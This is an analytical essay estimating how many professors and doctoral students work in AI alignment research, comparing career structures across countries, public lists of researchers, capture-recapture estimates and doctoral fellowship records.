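# Professors and doctoral students in AI alignment research: how many there are, how they are hired, and where they go

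## What is being counted: academic careers and the boundaries of alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes deliberate misuse of AI, loss of human control over it, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. AI companies, non-profit institutes and government bodies do much of this work. Universities do some of it too, and they award the doctorates, so the number of professors who work on alignment limits how many people can earn a doctorate in it.

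Nobody keeps a census of alignment professors or their doctoral students. Estimates can vary greatly depending on which jobs count as professorships and which research counts as alignment.

### From doctoral student to tenured professor

A doctoral student spends several years on original research under a supervisor and finishes with a thesis. In the United States, many start straight after a bachelor's degree and take courses for the first year or two. In continental Europe, most already hold a master's degree when they start.

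Graduates who want to stay in research often become postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, two large public funders of American science, agreed to define a postdoc as someone with a doctorate in a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training" (NIH and NSF, 2007). However, the National Science Board's *Postdoctoral Researchers* (2018) warns that conditions vary widely and that formal job titles can be an unreliable guide to what people do, which makes the title less useful for counting than the definition suggests.

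The next step in North America is a tenure-track post as assistant professor, which some people reach straight from the doctorate. The University of Memphis' *Faculty Handbook* describes a typical case. The assistant professor has a probationary period of six years and applies for tenure in the sixth. If the university refuses, the job ends after a seventh year. The average probationary period at American four-year institutions is 5.7 years, according to a survey by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

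Tenure is an appointment without an end date. According to the AAUP's *Tenure*, a university can end it only for adequate cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Tenure usually comes with promotion to associate professor, and promotion to full professor follows some years later. Most people who teach at American universities neither have tenure nor are on track for it. The same leaflet reports that 73% of faculty held contingent appointments in 2016, including part-time teachers, full-time staff off the tenure track and graduate teaching assistants. A count of everyone who teaches a class on AI safety would therefore measure something different from a count of tenure-track professors.

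The distinction matters because a professor can serve as a principal investigator (PI), who leads a research project, holds its grant and supervises the doctoral students who work on it. Stanford University's *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions* reserves this role on outside grants for members of its Academic Council and its medical faculty, because PIs set the intellectual direction of research and train graduate students. A postdoc at Stanford can win an exception for a career-development grant, but that grant can never support a graduate student. So a postdoc with a grant for alignment research adds one researcher to the field, while an assistant professor with a similar grant can add several, and then several more as those students graduate.

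Professors also decide what their departments teach, and many students first encounter a research topic in a graduate course. Later in their careers, professors sit on the committees that hire new faculty. A committee without an alignment researcher has to rely on outside letters to evaluate an alignment candidate's papers, because it has no member who can judge them first-hand.

### Britain and continental Europe

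European universities arrange the same career differently, and a search for "tenure track" will miss most of the equivalent British posts. *Tenure and Tenure Track at LERU Universities* (Schiewer and Jehle, 2014), a comparison of research-intensive European universities, distinguishes tenure track from probation, which the North American term "tenure track" also covers. On a tenure track, a fixed-term contract leads to a permanent post at a higher level if the evaluation goes well, with no new competition, while probation leads to a permanent post at the same level. British lecturers are on probation, usually for two or three years, and universities very rarely dismiss them during it.

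The table lists the first professorial post in five systems. Its sources are Schiewer and Jehle and a guide to academic ranks from Informatics Europe, an association of computer science departments and research institutes.

| System | First professorial post | Terms | Equivalent to tenure track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Assistant professor | Fixed term, about six years, then a tenure review | Yes |
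| United Kingdom | Lecturer (at some universities, assistant professor) | Permanent after probation | Yes |
| Netherlands | Universitair docent | Usually permanent or tenure-track | Usually |
| France | Maître de conférences | Permanent | Yes |
| Germany | Juniorprofessor (grade W1) | Three years, renewable once | Only where the contract includes a tenure track |

German posts are the hardest to classify. A Juniorprofessor runs an independent research group but generally has to apply for a new post when the term ends. The grades above it, W2 and W3, are normally permanent, but LMU Munich's tenure-track W2 posts start with a six-year limit, and the university reserves the option to make them permanent. Schiewer and Jehle point out that official European career classifications also differ, with one placing a Juniorprofessor in its top stage and another in its second-highest.

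Professors and people who can supervise a doctorate are also not the same group in every country. According to Measey's *Habilitation, DSc and Tenure*, a maître de conférences in France needs a further qualification, the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, before advising doctoral students. A French department may therefore have a permanent alignment researcher who cannot yet supervise a doctoral student alone. In Germany, conversely, some fellowships let a researcher lead a group without a professorship. For most purposes, it is sensible to count people in permanent posts, or on probation or a tenure track towards one, whatever their local title, and to count group leaders without such a post separately.

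### Four research areas and one awkward case

An alignment researcher might ask whether a chatbot trained on people's ratings has learned to flatter the raters, and what change in training would make it honest. An AI safety researcher working outside alignment might ask whether a model's knowledge of virology is enough to help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. In that case, the danger may come from the model doing exactly what its user wants.

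Fairness research studies discrimination and unequal treatment by AI systems. A typical question is whether a credit-scoring model turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same repayment record. Robustness research studies how to keep a model's behaviour correct when its inputs are unusual or hostile, such as whether a car's camera system still recognises a stop sign after someone puts stickers on it.

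These areas overlap, and no authority sets their boundaries. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found no accepted definition of AI safety research and wrote its own, which includes robustness and unwanted bias along with alignment. By that definition, the credit-scoring study and the stop-sign study would both normally count as AI safety. But there is a case for a narrower definition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through tools, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a system can also fail when its objective does not match what people meant.

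The hardest case to classify is the jailbreak, an input that makes a chatbot ignore its rules. For example, a user wraps a request that the chatbot should refuse in a story, or adds a string of odd characters found by a computer search, and the chatbot complies. A paper on this attack is robustness research because the input is hostile, and safety research because the attack enables misuse. It can also be called alignment research, because the developer intended a refusal and training failed to produce one. A computer security department would consider the work part of its own field too.

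The choice of boundary affects the trend as well as the total. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI conference papers, groups robustness with defence, capability control and threat modelling. Together these made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025. A strict count that excludes the whole group would keep 82% of the papers in 2020 but only 40% in 2025. Over those five years, the strict count would therefore grow by about half the factor of the broad one (a calculation from the study's shares, not a result it reports).

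Half is an extreme figure, because the group includes work that someone counting strictly might well keep, such as research on controlling what a model can do. The 2020 sample is also probably small. The study marks shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, and its 2020 percentages are consistent with as few as 34 papers. The direction of the shift is still easy to believe, because jailbreaks hardly existed as a topic before chatbots were released to the public.

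### Three ways to count a person

Papers are easier to classify than people. A professor may have written two papers on jailbreaks, ten on image recognition and one on fairness, and have one student out of six working on an alignment topic. One can count this professor as one person, as a sixth of a full-time equivalent, or not at all.

The simplest approach is to count researchers by the label they give their own work on a homepage, in a directory or in a survey. This avoids overruling anyone's description of their work, but it misses people who do the work and avoid the name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the common link between "AI safety" and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, may exclude researchers who care about safe systems but do not share that worry. The largest group of papers they reviewed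 dealt with noisy data and outliers. Many researchers who write such papers would probably call their field robust machine learning and never appear in a directory of safety researchers.

Counting researchers by the labels they use can also include too many people. A professor who has studied adversarial inputs for ten years can add "AI safety" to a homepage without changing the research, perhaps because students or a new funder ask for it. Readers can't tell from the homepage alone whether that professor has joined the field or only renamed an old interest.

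A second approach ignores labels and judges papers by their content. At conference scale this requires software, since the 12 venues in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) published 102,329 papers. ETO's procedure is a fair example. Staff first marked a sample of articles as safety research or not. The team then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, so up to about a quarter of the articles a rule picked out could be wrong. A classifier learned from the combined output of the rules and then sorted every English-language AI article in the database, which left work in other languages out of the count. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates.

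Having people read and select the papers also has problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from 2,783 search results and kept 383 papers. One of their tests was whether a paper's stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI, so their method still relied partly on how researchers describe their own work, which it was supposed to avoid. They acknowledge some bias from their own annotations. They also left out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss and publish ideas. Any count based on papers also misses first-year doctoral students who have not yet published one.

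The last approach is to count whoever holds a grant from a safety funder or belongs to a safety centre. Funders and centres keep records, so the names are usually reliable, but this approach misses some people who do safety research. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Kasirzadeh had support from AI2050, a philanthropic programme at Schmidt Sciences, and Gyevnar had support from a British public centre for doctoral training in natural language processing. A count based on AI philanthropy would include Kasirzadeh, the professor, but miss Gyevnar, the doctoral student, although they contributed equally to the paper. The approach can also overstate how many people work on safety, because a professor may take a safety grant for one project, or lend a name to a centre, and spend the rest of their time on other work.

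### People in post and people on the move

A stock is the number of people in a position at one moment, such as all the alignment professors employed today, while a flow is the number who enter or leave over a period, such as a year's new appointments. This year's stock is last year's plus the people who joined, minus those who left. If the number joining each year is steady, the stock settles at that number multiplied by the average number of years people stay.

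Schiewer and Jehle's survey shows that the number of people on a university's tenure track is a poor guide to how many it hires each year. In 2012 KU Leuven, in Belgium, had 101 people on its tenure track and hired 21 that year, while Lund University, in Sweden, had 121 and hired eight. Leuven's contracts ran for five years, so hiring 21 people a year would give a total of 105, close to the actual number. Lund's ran for up to six years, so hiring eight a year would give only 48. Either Lund had hired far more people in earlier years or the two universities kept their records differently. Schiewer and Jehle caution that the data were collected in different ways.

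Doctoral students enter the count when they are admitted and leave it when they graduate or withdraw, so their number at any time depends on how long a degree takes as well as on how many people start one. Professors can enter the count when a university hires them to work on alignment, or when they switch to it in a post they already hold, which requires no job advert or new salary. They can leave it by moving to a company or by switching to another subject in the same post.

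The date when a professor moved into alignment research depends on the method of counting. Suppose a professor began publishing on adversarial inputs in 2018, won a safety grant in 2023 and put "AI safety" on her homepage in 2025. If the definition of the field includes robustness, she entered it in 2018 according to her papers. She entered in 2023 according to a funder's records, and in 2025 according to a directory of self-described safety researchers. Anyone who compared an old count by papers with a new count by homepages could mistake her for a new arrival.

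## Counting professors from public lists

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that opposes the development of AI that could endanger humanity on a large scale, keeps a public list of professors who want to be known for working on AI safety. The list is the faculty section of FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community* web page, which has a separate section for other researchers. The faculty section has 34 names in a copy of the page from 20 April 2024. By 23 November 2026 it had 64, which is growth of about 28% a year.

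### Who joins the faculty list

Professors get onto the list by applying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Membership Community*, staff review applications three times a year and publish a profile of everyone they accept. Since nobody is listed merely because someone else thought their papers relevant, the list is a fairly good record of self-identification.

Members can also apply for up to $3,000 a year in travel money and receive invitations to events. The most valuable benefit for a professor is probably the chance to get doctoral students and postdocs paid for by FLI's Vitalik Buterin fellowships. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, a notice for applicants, describes five years of funding. At American, British and Canadian universities, the funding covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000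 a year for research expenses. FLI also tells fellowship applicants to use the page to find a supervisor.

A professor with a mild interest in safety and a tight budget therefore has much more reason to apply than one with plenty of grants and students. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is not on the list. David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, and Dawn Song of Berkeley are not on it either. The word "existential" may put off other professors, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned.

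Not everyone in the faculty section is a tenure-track professor. Going by the titles on the page, 28 people are assistant professors, eight are associate professors and 18 are professors, which makes 54. Three more have a university but no title: Aysajan Eziz (Western University), Laurence Aitchison (Bristol) and Reuth Mirsky (Tufts). The remaining seven have titles that usually fall outside the tenure track, or at least leave it in doubt:

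| Name | Institution | Title on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | Research Professor |
| Brad Knox | Texas at Austin | Research Associate Professor |
| Clark Barrett | Stanford | Professor (Research) |
| Fazl Barez | Oxford | Senior Researcher |
| Michael Hippke | Sonneberg Observatory | Lecturer |
| Michele Neitz | San Francisco (law) | Visiting Professor / Director |
| Vincent Fortuin | Helmholtz AI, TU Munich | Research group leader |

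Five of those seven joined the faculty section after April 2024, so the growth rate depends on whether they count. The number of people with standard professorial titles grew from 32 to 54, or about 22% a year. Including the three people without a title raises the rate to about 25%. Both rates apply the 2026 titles to the 2024 names, because the older copy gives no titles. The faculty category is also loose. A Future of Life Institute copy from 13 September 2026 has 63 faculty names, and the one name added by November was Barez, the senior researcher at Oxford, whom the 2024 page had listed among the other researchers.

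People also don't seem to be removed from the list. All 34 people from April 2024 were still on it 31 months later. If even one professor in 20 left their job each year, about four of the 34 should have left by then. At least one entry looks doubtful. McAleese (2025) reports in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, but the list still has Bowman as an assistant professor there. He may well have kept the post, but a student looking for a supervisor there would want to ask.

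So 28% probably overstates how fast the number of alignment professors is growing. The total doesn't fall when professors leave, and some of the 30 newcomers, such as Philip Torr of Oxford and Elad Hazan of Princeton, were already senior when they joined and may not have been new to the subject.

### Counting organisation by organisation

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the whole field, inside and outside universities. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes work on AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed organisations that do such work and estimated how many full-time researchers each one had. His sources, from most to least reliable, were staff pages, answers from people who worked at the organisations, counts of authors on publications and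 forum posts, and LinkedIn.

The totals were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 non-technical ones, with a range of 41 to 203. He rounded these to 300 and 100, which is where the often-repeated figure of 400 people comes from.

The largest entry in the technical table was "Other", with 80 people. It covered independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students who posted on the AI Alignment Forum but did not work at any of the listed organisations. An earlier version used a cruder count of forum authors. A commenter pointed out that four or five of the most prominent were already in the table under their employers, so McAleese went through six months of authors by hand.

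McAleese's 2025 survey found 604 technical full-time equivalents (FTE) at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTE at 49. When a reader asked how he reached these numbers, he said that he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess".

The two surveys give several different growth rates:

| Measure | Technical | Non-technical |
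|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted in 2022 | 28% a year | – |
| Curve fitted in 2025 | 21% a year | about 30% a year |
| From the rounded totals of 2022 and 2025 (arithmetic) | 26% a year | 71% a year |

Much of the apparent 71% growth in non-technical work came from a better search. The 2025 total includes 48 FTE at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which all existed before 2019 but were missing from the 2022 table.

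A change in method also explains much of the fall in the technical rate from 28% to 21%. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from nothing to its current size. In 2025 he gave each one its current size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. That inflates the counts for the early years and lowers the growth rate. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, compared with about 50 in the new model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

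Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 survey put the technical field in 2016 at fewer than 50 people, while the 2025 survey put it at more than 100. The reader argued that if each new survey was adding people who had been working on safety all along, the current total is probably too low as well, by something like 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revision to a longer list of organisations and a new assumption about their size. Only the longer list supports the reader's argument, so the true undercount is probably smaller than the reader suggested, although nobody has worked out by how much.

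The company figures drew the most surprise. The 2025 table lists 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese said he had tried to count teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might sometimes work on safety.

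The same weakness matters at least as much in universities, where researchers normally divide their time between topics. The 2025 table lists 14 professors' groups, which account for 101 of its 629 technical FTE. The 101 includes students as well as professors, and the 629 includes organisations that have closed. A professor appears in the table only if outsiders recognise their group as a safety organisation, so someone with six students, two of them working on alignment, would be easy to miss.

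### Estimating how many professors are missing

Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate roughly how many people are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. For professors, being on the first list serves as the mark.

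McAleese's 2025 table lists the groups of 14 professors. Ten of them are also on FLI's list: Bowman, Vincent Conitzer, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, He He, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Scott Niekum, Jacob Steinhardt, Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy. The other four are Bau, Song, Shi Feng of George Washington University and Yaodong Yang of Peking University.

The simplest estimate multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, so 64 × 14 / 10 gives about 90. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small samples. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of people on both, the estimated population N is:

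N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

N = (65 × 15) / 11 − 1 ≈ 88

The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 64 to 111. The low end is impossible because the two lists already contain 68 different people. The method's assumptions are a much bigger problem than sampling error, and we can see directly that the estimate of 88 is too low.

80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, keeps a third list, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. A copy from November 2025 has 58 people. Together, the three lists contain 105 different names. Some of these people are not tenure-track professors, but the estimate of 88 came from lists that also included such people, and it was meant to cover people missing from the lists as well as those on them.

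The formula assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, which is clearly false here. Professors who know the AI safety community hear about FLI's fellowships and apply to join its list, and McAleese has heard of their groups. A professor who works on similar problems but goes to other conferences may be on neither list. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too small.

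The size of the undercount depends on how different the missing professors are. Of the 14 professors in McAleese's table, 71% joined FLI's list. Nobody knows the rate for everyone else in the field, but if it was half as high, the list's other 54 names would represent about 151 people, and the total would be about 165. If it was a third as high, the total would be about 241.

The method also works best when the population stays the same between the two samples, but the table dates from September 2025 and the latest copy of FLI's list is from 14 months later. A professor who entered the field in 2026 could be on the list but couldn't be in the table.

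The estimate depends heavily on the date of FLI's list. With the 34 names listed in April 2024, the same formula gives 47 professors instead of 88. All ten professors who match were already on the list then, and none of the 30 people added later is in McAleese's table. The table contains mainly professors who were already well known, so each new name on FLI's list raises the estimate without adding to the overlap. The difference of 41 therefore doesn't show that 41 professors entered the field in the meantime.

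#### A second attempt with the supervisor list

The supervisor list from 80,000 Hours makes a better partner for FLI's, because it is longer and reaches further outside the safety community. It has 19 people in common with the 64:

N = (65 × 59) / 20 − 1 ≈ 191

Here the 95% range for sampling error is about 135 to 246. The result is more than twice the previous one because only a third of the possible supervisors are on FLI's list, compared with 71% of the professors in McAleese's table.

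That share varies a great deal by topic. Three of the four people 80,000 Hours lists under machine learning security are FLI members, but only one of the 11 under interpretability is, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto. Interpretability is popular among researchers who study language or vision and may never describe their work as safety. The formula treats all professors as equally likely to join FLI's community, so it will tend to undercount those in areas like interpretability.

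Another error makes the estimate too high. The list is of *potential* supervisors, so a professor can be on it because someone judged their research suitable, even if the professor wouldn't call it alignment or safety. If 15 of the 58 wouldn't, and none of those 15 is an FLI member, removing them would cut the estimate from 191 to 142. A few other entries don't belong in a count of professors, such as Peter Clark, whose affiliation is the Allen Institute for AI, not a university.

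The first problem is worse when the supervisor list is compared with McAleese's table. Eleven of his 14 professors are on the supervisor list, so the formula gives a total of 73 professors, far below the 105 already known by name.

#### People on none of the lists

Researchers missing from all three lists are easy to find. *AI trust and safety research*, a page from the Vector Institute in Toronto, describes David Duvenaud's work on catastrophic risks from future systems and Gillian Hadfield's on AI governance. Neither is on any of the lists, although Grosse, who appears on the same page, is on two. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, Maksym Andriushchenko leads an AI Safety and Alignment group in Tübingen, Germany. He is also missing from the lists, though as a principal investigator at a research institute he would be a borderline case in a count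 of tenure-track professors.

New alignment funding is also reaching people who are on none of the lists. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, two fellows at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, won grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (Amii, 2026). The institute reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 60 projects won funding. The number of applications is not a count of professors, and some people will have applied because money was available. Even so, 466 institutions is a lot for a field of one or two hundred professors, which suggests that many academics are at least willing to do alignment research.

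The lists also have almost no coverage of China. FLI's faculty section and the supervisor list include nobody at a Chinese university, and McAleese's table includes only Yang. Capture-recapture can't correct for this. It uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many people were missed by chance, but the overlap gives no information about professors who had no realistic chance of being on either list.

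### Academics who do relevant work under another name

The estimates so far cover people explicitly associated with alignment or safety. 80,000 Hours warns in its career guide *AI safety technical research* that a lot of relevant academic work in areas such as interpretability and adversarial examples doesn't carry those labels. The field could be much larger if it includes the people who do this work.

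Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much larger. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, started from the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then filtered this population with four percentages:

- C, the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable
- S, the share that aims to make current systems safe
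- CS, the share of capabilities research that also helps with current safety
- SL, the share of current safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI

The share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety is then:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

As an invented example, let C be 90%, CS 10%, S 5% and SL 10%. Capabilities research that benefits current safety is then 9% of the total, and direct safety research is another 5%. A tenth of that combined 14% helps with the long-term problem, so SR is 1.4%, which is equivalent to about 1,200 to 1,400 academics of all ranks, only some of them professors.

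Both terms contain SL, so the answer is proportional to it. If only 1% of current safety research is useful in the long term, the same calculation gives about 120 to 140 academics. Disagreement about SL alone could change the answer by a factor of ten.

Leech then assumed that this adjacent work was 80% less useful, per unit, than research aimed directly at advanced AI. With the invented percentages above, the 1,200 to 1,400 academics would contribute as much as about 235 to 290 dedicated researchers. He thought even this estimate was conservative because it excluded industry and other academic disciplines, as well as prominent university safety centres, whose work he counted separately.

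He argued for counting such people partly because ordinary academic research had produced ideas that alignment researchers later used. Two examples are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs designed to make it fail. He also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment. Five years later, McAleese's table listed that centre at 20 FTE.

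Several commenters accepted that academia was large but thought the discount was far too small. One argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else will rarely solve its central problems. This commenter thought the dedicated safety community had done about 70% of the work by value, which would imply a much steeper discount than 80%. The commenter also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then two from the safety community in a single recent year that he himself considered more significant.

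Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected, since so many academics study animals. A third was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risk would make a researcher's work 10% less useful or 98% less. In reply, Leech conceded that the nine contributions were just ones he had come across, and said he would have preferred to weight people by the value of their work if anyone had measured it. He concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

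I agree with the critics about usefulness, but the dispute matters less for a headcount than it did for Leech, who wanted to know how neglected the problem was.

Discounting the value of a professor's work does not change the number of professors. A narrower count excludes most of these academics because they do not say they work on alignment.

Leech's approach still raises estimates of the whole field noticeably, even under a strict definition. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the field for 80,000 Hours in three ways and tried to leave out indirect work each time. All three figures are for technical research, with 90% ranges:

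| Method | Mean FTE | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 | 76–536 |
| McAleese's 2022 survey, slightly adjusted | 267 | 110–552 |
| Leech's model, with stricter percentages | 580 | 125–1,848 |

The model that starts from academia gives two to three times as many people as the lists of organisations, and its range is by far the widest. Hilton combined the three methods, added people working on governance and strategy, and estimated a total of about 400. This replaced an earlier figure of 300, and he attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than growth in the field.

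The count of professors depends more on the definition than on how precisely the arithmetic is done. The narrow definition below counts only professors who have joined FLI's community. The middle one also counts those whom McAleese or 80,000 Hours judged to qualify, and the wide one requires neither.

| Definition | Estimate | Date | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: people on FLI's list with a standard professorial title | 54, or 57 with the three people who have no title | November 2026 | Too low, because many professors never apply; departures that stay on the list offset this slightly |
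| Middle: people whom at least one of the three lists connects with alignment or safety, plus those the lists miss | 105 known names; about 190 by capture-recapture | September 2025 to November 2026 | Too low for China and for people outside the safety community; too high because some are not tenure-track or do not use the label |
| Wide: academics of any rank whose AI research helps with long-term safety | About 120 to 1,400, using Leech's population and invented percentages | 2020 | Unknown in direction; includes many people who are not professors |

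## Counting doctoral students from groups and fellowships

No register records doctoral students by research topic, so nobody can look up how many work on AI safety. Universities report enrolments by department or degree, and a computer science doctorate could be about databases or chatbots that deceive their users.

One way around this is to multiply the number of professors by an estimate of how many safety students each one has. Under the middle definition of an alignment or safety professor, this gives roughly 150 to 400 students. Counting the people who hold fellowships meant for such students gives only about 35 to 50. Most safety students never hold one of these fellowships, so the second figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

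### Students in professors' groups

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 16 active organisations at universities, with a total of 131 FTE, or 22% of the technical total of 604. Thirteen of them are individual professors' groups, which have 96 FTE between them, an average of 7.4. These groups range from Roman Yampolskiy's, with one FTE, to David Krueger's, with 15. The other three are the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 FTE, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with 10, and a student team at Harvard with five.

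Those figures include the professors. Subtracting one FTE per group for them leaves 83, or 6.4 per group. A university group usually also has some postdocs, and often master's students and visitors, but McAleese doesn't count doctoral students separately. If between half and three quarters of the remaining FTE are doctoral students, the 13 groups have 42 to 62 of them, or three to five each. Both fractions are assumptions, and the FTE figures are guesses. If some students work on safety only part-time, the number of students would be higher than the number of FTE.

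For professors outside McAleese's table, one or two safety students each seems a fair guess, rather than three to five. The table covers only widely recognised safety groups, which are probably larger than most. About half the professors on FLI's list are assistant professors, and someone two years into a first post may have only a couple of students in total. Many senior professors have big groups in which hardly anyone works on safety.

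The next table combines the two rates. It gives no students to Samuel Bowman, whose group closed in 2024.

| Faculty estimate | Students in recognised groups | Students of other professors, at one or two each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 54 professors on FLI's list | 29–43 | 44–88 | About 70–130 |
| Middle, known names only: 105 | 42–62 | 91–182 | About 130–240 |
| Middle, including people the lists miss: 190 | 42–62 | 176–352 | About 220–410 |

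Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the less well-known professors. The total in the bottom row would be about 140 if they averaged half a safety student each, and about 580 if they averaged three.

#### Students with two supervisors, and students the lists miss

Multiplying the number of students per professor by the number of professors counts some students twice, because they have two supervisors. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, pays for a doctoral fellowship. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* together contain short biographies of 30 people. Eighteen of them are doctoral students who name a supervisor, and nine of those 18 name two.

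For example, Julia Karbing and Sumeet Ramesh Motwani at Oxford both work with Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt. Each professor would report two students, so anyone adding up the groups would get four students instead of two.

The 18 students have an average of 1.5 supervisors each (27 student–supervisor pairs). If that average held for all safety students, and every supervisor were in the faculty count, the bottom row of the table would fall from 220–410 to about 145–275. The real correction is likely to be smaller, because many second supervisors work on other topics and aren't on any list of safety professors. A range of 150 to 400 allows for some double counting without assuming the worst case.

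The estimate also misses students whose supervisors are not safety professors. Of the same 18 fellows, two work with Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, who is in McAleese's table, and two with Stuart Russell, who leads CHAI. The other 14 have supervisors outside the table. A few of those supervisors are on other lists, such as Torr, who is on FLI's. But the fellows include doctoral students in statistics, cognitive science and information studies, where someone looking for alignment researchers might not look. Cooperative AI draws on economics and game theory, so its students are probably more scattered across fields than alignment students in general.

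A figure of 200 to 400 safety-focused doctoral students also circulates online. It comes from a wiki, where it is labeled as the author's own estimate. It is close to the bottom row of the table, but both estimates involve guesswork, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

Fellowship records are useful because they list people by name. Since 2018, four schemes have made 93 awards to current or incoming doctoral students.

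| Scheme | Classes | Fellows | What the research has to concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018–2022 | 41 | Machine learning, with an interest in AI's long-term impacts |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2022–2026 | 17 | Existential risk from AI |
| FLI's US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship | 2025–2026 | 5 | AI governance in the two countries |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2025–2026 | 30 | Problems of cooperation that involve AI |

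#### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran the oldest of the four. The 2022 class had 11 people, at an expected cost of about $1.84 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Earlier classes were smaller, with seven people chosen from more than 180 applicants in 2018, eight from more than 175 in 2019 and ten from more than 380 in 2020.

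Open Philanthropy announced four fellows from 397 applicants for the 2021 class, but then described five. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, also reports five. Five of 397 is an acceptance rate of 1.3%.

Applicants needed academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term impacts of AI a central focus of their research, but they did not need to be doing safety research already. In the 2021 class, Collin Burns wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned with human values, while Jared Quincy Davis worked on the computational cost of machine learning, with applications in structural biology and industrial control. The total of 41 includes both, although only Burns would clearly belong in a count by research topic.

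Open Philanthropy's list ends with the class of 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes an open scheme that can pay for a doctorate, but also for a master's degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of private study. It does not say how many doctoral students the scheme has funded. The funder may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, so even a full list of recipients would probably not include safety students with good university stipends.

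#### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute applies a much stricter rule to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. It defines existential safety research as work on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical work that could help make that risk extremely low. Interpretability research counts if it helps people judge whether a system's future behaviour could be catastrophic. Research to stop self-driving cars colliding counts only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

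The Future of Life Institute's page listed 17 fellows in October 2026. Eight were in the 2022 class, and no class since has had more than three. The August copy of the page listed 15 fellows and placed Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, whereas the October copy places him in the class of 2026 at Oxford. Someone who took the 2023 class from the August copy and the 2026 class from the October copy would count Duan twice.

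Fellows who join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or a similar company within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any stock options. This condition applies even to jobs on safety teams, so it may lead students who want those jobs to look for funding elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. FLI also has a smaller governance fellowship, for which it lists three fellows for 2025 and two for 2026.

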